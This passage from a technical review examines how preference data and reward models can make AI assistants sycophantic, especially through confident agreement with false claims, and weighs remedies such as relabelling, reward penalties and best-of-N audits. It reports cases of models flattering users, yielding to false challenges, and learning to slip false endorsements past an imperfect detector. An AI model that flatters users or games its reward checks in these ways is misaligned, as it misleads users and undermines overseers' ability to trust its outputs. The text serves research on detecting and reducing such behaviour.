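Here h is the model's numerical representation of the text, f contains the four measurements, and the last term multiplies the two together. Comparing predictions on held-out pairs with and without that term would show whether a measurement's effect depends on the text. Testing whether two measurements interact, such as length and toxicity, would also require adding the product of those two measurements. The researchers report neither comparison.

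The gain is also large enough that it should be replicated. All four measurements come from text the models could already read, and 83% is well above the roughly 72% of the large preference model that Sharma and colleagues used for comparison, though the two figures come from different selections of HH-RLHF pairs. Agreement and confidence were not measured, so even a confirmed interaction would not be direct evidence about sycophancy.

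### Length and endorsement

Features can also be correlated without interacting. Lamparth and colleagues measured the association between length and endorsement in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, limited to cases where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labelled whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour.

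Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjustment for the prompt and the model that wrote them. This may be because telling someone they were wrong takes more explaining. When the researchers asked the models separately for a yes-or-no verdict, they found no reliable association between the verdict and the length of the response (estimate 15 characters shorter, interval 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer).

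The dataset contains no preference labels, so it can't show whether people prefer short endorsements, long endorsements or neither. It does show why an auditor should adjust for length. Suppose every 100 extra characters add 0.1 to the log-odds that labellers prefer a response. Endorsing responses would then lose about 0.12 just for being shorter, and an audit that ignored length would underestimate how much labellers like endorsement. In data like Keough's, such an audit would usually overestimate it.

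### The missing test of agreement and confidence

A direct test would need three things that no study here combines:

| Study | Varied agreement | Varied another feature separately | Recorded choices between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Yes | Explanation, but only in corrections | Yes |
| Hosking and colleagues | No | Assertiveness | No, ratings and error flags |
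| Sun and Wang | Yes | Praise | No, ratings |
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Yes | Human-like style | No, ratings |
| Oprea and Bâra | No | No | Yes, in existing data |
| Lamparth and colleagues, disputes | No | No | No |

The closest analysis of public preference data is by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who break down agreement by claim validity, but claim validity is a property of the prompt rather than the response. Neither their breakdown nor the studies in the table can show whether labellers prefer agreement with a false claim more strongly when both responses are confident.

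Existing data could probably support a first test of whether confidence changes how often raters prefer inappropriate agreement. The published figures for HH-RLHF imply that exactly one response agreed inappropriately in roughly 2,600 of the graded pairs. If a quarter of the responses in those pairs are confident, independently of the other features, both responses would be confident in about 160 pairs and both hesitant in about 1,460. Comparing how often the agreeing response wins in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points. Detecting a smaller difference would require more data or a regression that also uses the pairs with unequal confidence. The main work would be labeling confidence separately from agreement.

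## What to do when a combination is found

A combination that labellers reward may barely affect the assistant's answers or may come to dominate them. The developer should estimate which is more likely before changing anything, because every remedy has drawbacks.

### Whether training would amplify the combination

Shapira and colleagues use the idealized formula for training, which weights each response by e^(βr) at optimization strength β, to work out how any behaviour changes. Let g be 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for all others. For a single prompt,

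$$P_\beta(g=1) - P_0(g=1) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Here P₀ and P_β are the probabilities before and after training. The covariance and Z, the average of e^(βr), are both computed over the starting model's responses. A behaviour therefore becomes more common when the responses that show it have a higher average e^(βr) than the rest.

When optimization is weak (small β), e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the condition for agreement to increase reduces to agreeing responses having a higher mean reward than the others. An audit of agreement alone measures roughly this difference.

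In the worked example from earlier, the gap is zero, but the averages of e^(βr) differ, which explains why strong optimization still increases agreement:

| β | Average e^(βr), agreeing responses | Average e^(βr), other responses | Share that agree | Share that agree confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 26.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 31.8% | 21.3% |
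| 5 | 5.19 | 0.81 | 68.2% | 66.0% |

The agreeing responses have more varied rewards. Most score −0.3, but a quarter are confident and score +0.6, whereas no response that doesn't agree scores above 0. As β grows, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest scores. At β = 5, each confident agreement has a weight of e^3, or about 20, and together they account for nearly all of the 5.19. A developer who compared only the mean rewards for agreement would have predicted no change at any value of β.

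Comparing means does work if the developer compares the combination with all other responses. Confident agreement has a reward of 0.6 and the others average −0.12, so even weak optimization makes confident agreement more common.

Rare high rewards can also reduce sycophancy. Suppose every agreeing response to a prompt scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Agreement has the higher mean, so it becomes more common under weak optimization. At β = 2, the average of e^(βr) is about 7 for agreement and 221 for corrections, so agreement becomes rarer. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example.

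They also tested how well the mean gap predicts behaviour with real reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts in which a user expressed a false belief, the gap was positive, meaning that the average reward for agreeing exceeded the average reward for correcting. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and selected the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. The mean gap was therefore a useful guide to whether sycophancy would rise or fall overall on these prompts, although they did not test combinations of features.

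The formula assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and an optimizer that reaches the exact solution. Real reward models have errors, training stops early, and what a model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. The worked example also gives every confident agreement the same reward, though real scores would vary within each kind of response. The table is therefore more useful as a warning about which kinds of response could become more common than as a forecast of their percentages.

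### Changing the preference data

If the combination is likely to grow, the most direct remedy is to relabel the pairs that reward it. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward gap between agreement and correction can come only from pairs that compare the two. The same reasoning applies to a combination, so the developer can leave most of the dataset unchanged. Among 15,000 random pairs in the worked example, about 1,760 compare confident agreement with another kind of response. If one prompt in ten contains a false claim, about 176 of those pairs need new labels. Having three fact-checkers judge each pair would take about 530 judgments.

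Reversing the labels automatically would take less work but would be riskier. Some responses that corrected the user lost because they were wrong, rude or unhelpful, and reversing their labels would reward those faults. Also, if confident agreement lost every comparison, the Bradley-Terry model would keep lowering the reward for it without limit, since no finite difference in reward gives a win rate of 0%.

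Relabelling also depends on the reward model being able to tell false claims from correct ones. Suppose it can't, and labellers choose confident agreement 67% of the time whether the claim is false or correct. Relabelling every pair with a false claim so that confident agreement loses would lower its overall win rate to about 60%. The reward model would then reward agreement with correct claims less, while still rewarding agreement with false ones. On a different problem, Movva and colleagues found that relabelling harmful examples in Chatbot Arena greatly improved safety without harming general performance.

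Reweighting needs no new labels, but giving less weight to every pair in the affected cell doesn't change the win rate within that cell. A flexible reward model could still learn the same preference from those pairs, only less precisely. Rebalancing the slices of a dataset, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose, mainly helps when the reward model generalizes from one kind of prompt to another.

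To change what a model learns from the cell, the developer has to give more weight to the pairs in which the correction won. If confident agreement beats a hesitant correction 64.6% of the time, those pairs need about 1.8 times the weight of the others to bring the weighted rate down to 50%, and about 7.3 times to bring it down to 20%. At 7.3 times, the data carry only about half as much information, because the heavily weighted pairs determine most of the result. Reweighting overrides the labellers just as relabelling does, but without anybody checking the facts.

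The developer might instead collect new pairs that separate the features, using the design with four responses to each prompt. This is the best remedy when the existing pairs can't show whether labellers liked the agreement, the confidence or something that came with them. It is also the most expensive. A set of 400 prompts needs 1,600 controlled responses and at least 800 judgments, and a sensible design would also include correct claims, which doubles the work. If the original labellers prefer confident falsehoods, similar people given the same instructions will too, so the new labellers need time and reference material to check the claims.

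Having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the responses may also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when trained on people's judgments of answers to their own prompts, because those people often share the misconception in the prompt. They did not test this, but a developer could do so cheaply by having both the prompt writers and independent labellers judge some of the same pairs.

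### Penalizing the combination in the reward

A developer who can't fix the data can adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making agreement with a false claim more common. It subtracts a penalty λ from every response that agrees with the claim:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) for agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average for the others. Of all the models that satisfy the constraint, this correction gives the one closest to the uncorrected trained model in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

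In the worked example at β = 5, the penalty is log(5.19/0.81)/5, or about 0.37. It keeps agreement at 25% as intended, but the agreeing responses change. The next table compares this penalty with two other corrections, assuming every prompt contains a false claim. One penalizes agreement and confidence separately, each just enough to keep that feature at 25%. The other penalizes only responses that have both features.

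| At β = 5 | Agreement | Confidence | Confident agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| No penalty | 68% | 68% | 66% |
| Penalty on agreement | 25% | 29% | 24% |
| Separate penalties on agreement and confidence | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Penalty on the combination | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With separate penalties on agreement (A) and confidence (C), the average of each is the same as before training, but confident agreement is almost four times as common. The penalties change a and c in the formula r = aA + cC + dAC, but leave d at 1.2. Whatever the separate penalties are, training multiplies the odds ratio between the two features by e^(βd), which is about 400 here, so agreement and confidence end up in the same responses. Only a penalty on the product AC can prevent this.

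The penalty on the combination is about 0.67. It also reduces confident corrections from 19% of responses to 6%, because the labellers in this example penalize confidence in responses that don't agree. A developer who wants firm corrections would have to change that part of the reward too.

Penalizing the combination on every prompt would also reduce warranted agreement. If labellers have the same preferences when the user's claim is correct, the penalty would hold confident agreement with correct claims at 6%, whereas training without it would raise the rate to 66%. An assistant trained on the penalized reward might hedge when a user correctly says that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. The loss could be substantial in real data, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

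Shapira and colleagues avoid this loss in theory by applying their penalty only to false claims. In practice, this requires a way to identify false claims. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of false claims and mistakes 10% of correct claims for false ones. If 100 out of 1,000 prompts contain a false claim and the other 900 contain a correct one, the penalty would apply to 80 prompts with false claims and 90 with correct claims. More than half of the penalized prompts would come from users who were right.

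The reward also requires a detector that evaluates every response during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply beliefs without stating them, and that a neutral answer is hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement. A model trained against an imperfect detector can learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by endorsing a false claim in wording that the detector classifies as neutral. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

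An intervention against sycophancy can also reduce agreement with correct facts. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examines steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. The steering direction was meant to reduce sycophancy but turned out to capture agreement in general. Before steering, the model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time with casually worded prompts and 5% of the time with neutral ones. Steering reduced agreement with correct facts by 3% for casual wording and by 30% for neutral wording, where there had been little sycophancy to remove. A penalty on the reward works differently, but a developer should check whether it also reduces correct agreement.

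### When the correction changes other features

Even if a penalty works on its target, training may find another way to earn reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero:

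| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. There was no statistically significant change in how often the model gave in to a user's false suggestion.

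Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the length penalty, which discourages hedging phrases such as "it is possible that" because they take up tokens. Reward models also tend to score confident wording higher. This explanation is plausible, but the rise was small (0.04), and the experiment used one small model and one reward model. The much larger fall in TriviaQA accuracy could have other causes, such as answers that leave out useful reasoning. Whatever the cause, the penalty would shorten the assistant's answers but make the assistant worse overall.

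The unchanged result on the sycophancy test is only partly reassuring for a sycophancy audit. The average could stay the same even if the model shifted from hesitant to confident agreement, which is what happens with the separate penalties above.

### Why the original dataset can't certify a fix

Retesting on the preference dataset can't confirm that a correction worked, even if the bias appears to be gone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from a fixed set of prompts and responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts another feature or makes the model worse. More test questions of the same kind don't help, and neither would knowing the true quality of every response in the set.

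The proof uses four starting models that share the same audit data, reward model and correction, and differ only in how features are correlated in each model's own answers. Suppose the correction removes a reward for length. Training on the corrected reward then improves quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. The audit data can't distinguish these cases because it came from elsewhere and is identical in both.

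This result shows that a correction could fail, which doesn't mean that every correction will. But the length calibration described earlier did pass the usual check and still left a length bias within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success.

They also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the trained models' own answers for changes in true quality and in each of the other unwanted features. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families. Even then, the developer can claim only that the problem did not move to any of the tracked features.

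If the audit responses come from the starting model, the developer can estimate what training would produce without running it in full, by weighting each response by e^(βr). The percentages in the worked example come from this method. But when optimization is strong, the estimate depends on few responses. At β = 5 in the example, 1,000 weighted responses carry about as much information as 140 ordinary ones. The method also can't account for answers that the starting model never gave.

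### A check by best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling shows what a reward model would encourage, and it takes little compute. The starting model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N sampling changes a behaviour by N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is a response's quantile, the share of answers that score no higher than it does. This result is exact when ties are negligible, and it doesn't depend on how well training converges.

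The worked example gives these shares, with ties broken at random:

| Answers per prompt (N) | Agreement | Confident agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 22.8% |
| 8 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| 16 | 64.4% | 64.4% |

By N = 4, confident agreement has nearly quadrupled, but the overall share of answers that agree has fallen from 25.0% to 23.7%. A developer who looked only at the overall share would conclude that the reward model slightly discourages agreement. The share falls because choosing the best of a few answers quickly eliminates hesitant agreement, which has a low reward. It rises clearly only at N = 8, by which time almost every agreeing answer is confident.

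The developer should report the share of every combination of agreement and confidence at several values of N. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that tracking averages can miss changes that leave the average the same. Reporting these shares would show such changes in how agreement and confidence combine.

The developer could test this with 400 prompts that contain false claims and 400 that contain correct ones. The starting model would write 16 answers to each prompt, and the developer would score all 12,800. Random subsets of each prompt's 16 answers give the results for smaller N. A judge then labels the selected answers for agreement, confidence and length, without seeing the reward or N. With 400 prompts, a share of 23% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a rise from 6% to 23% would be obvious.

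The developer should run the test with both the original and the corrected reward. With a good correction, confident agreement with false claims would not grow with N, agreement with correct claims would stay largely intact, and answers would not become less accurate or much shorter. If the reward model was trained on relabelled pairs, the test also shows whether the model learned to distinguish false claims from correct ones.

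Best-of-N can select only from answers the starting model writes, while reinforcement learning may lead the model to new kinds of answer. The developer should therefore test a correction that passes best-of-N in a short training run before relying on it, but can reject one that fails without a training run.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

Sycophancy can come from preference data in which no response feature looks suspicious. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced a rise in sycophancy during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. When the model answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, they challenged the answer with messages such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

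Yet the preference pairs showed almost no sign of this. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.93% of chosen responses and 6.41% of rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a true premise. The dataset would have passed a check for agreement, even one stratified by claim validity. Only 11 conversations (0.004% of the data) contained a factual correction from the user, and none showed the model giving in.

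The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model gave in to users 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. Preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, apparently including faint traces of the larger model's general tendencies. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in more than a third of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reduced the rate to 0.6%.

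Swapping the labels is not a remedy, because that model's accuracy on the full set of questions dropped from about 58% to 39%. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious pairs with a method that had reduced a different unwanted behaviour, but sycophancy hardly changed. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. If so, relabelling any one cell would not remove it.

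Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of models, the log ratio of the pair's sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate fairly well (R² = 0.76). An auditor can therefore record which model produced each response and compare the sycophancy of the models behind the chosen and rejected responses. Blank and colleagues suggest keeping the two similar, for instance by having a judge choose between responses from a large pool of models. Pairs collected this way raised sycophancy less in OLMo.

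The researchers trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used only one kind of test. The size of the effect also depends on how the user words the challenge. When the user named a particular wrong answer, OLMo gave in about 97% of the time even before preference training, which left little room for an increase. The researchers also did not test combinations of response features, so a combination might explain part of the change, although the failure of filtering makes that less likely.

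### Changes that pass separately and fail together

A training run often combines preference data with other sources of reward, and auditing the preference data can't show how they will interact. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

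The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

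This account concerns a combination of training changes, so it is not evidence that labellers reward any combination of response features. It is also a cautious explanation after the fact, without published experiments that add or remove each change. It is still relevant to testing because changes can be harmless separately and harmful together, even without an interaction. Suppose the primary signal lowers the reward for agreeing with a false claim by 0.5, and two new signals each raise it by 0.3. Adding one new signal gives a total of −0.2, which still discourages false agreement, but adding both gives +0.1, which encourages it.

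Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released it. A developer who has corrected a preference dataset should therefore repeat the sycophancy tests on the final model, after making all other changes. A trial that asks users which model they like can't replace those tests, because users may like the new model for the same reason labellers chose the sycophantic responses.
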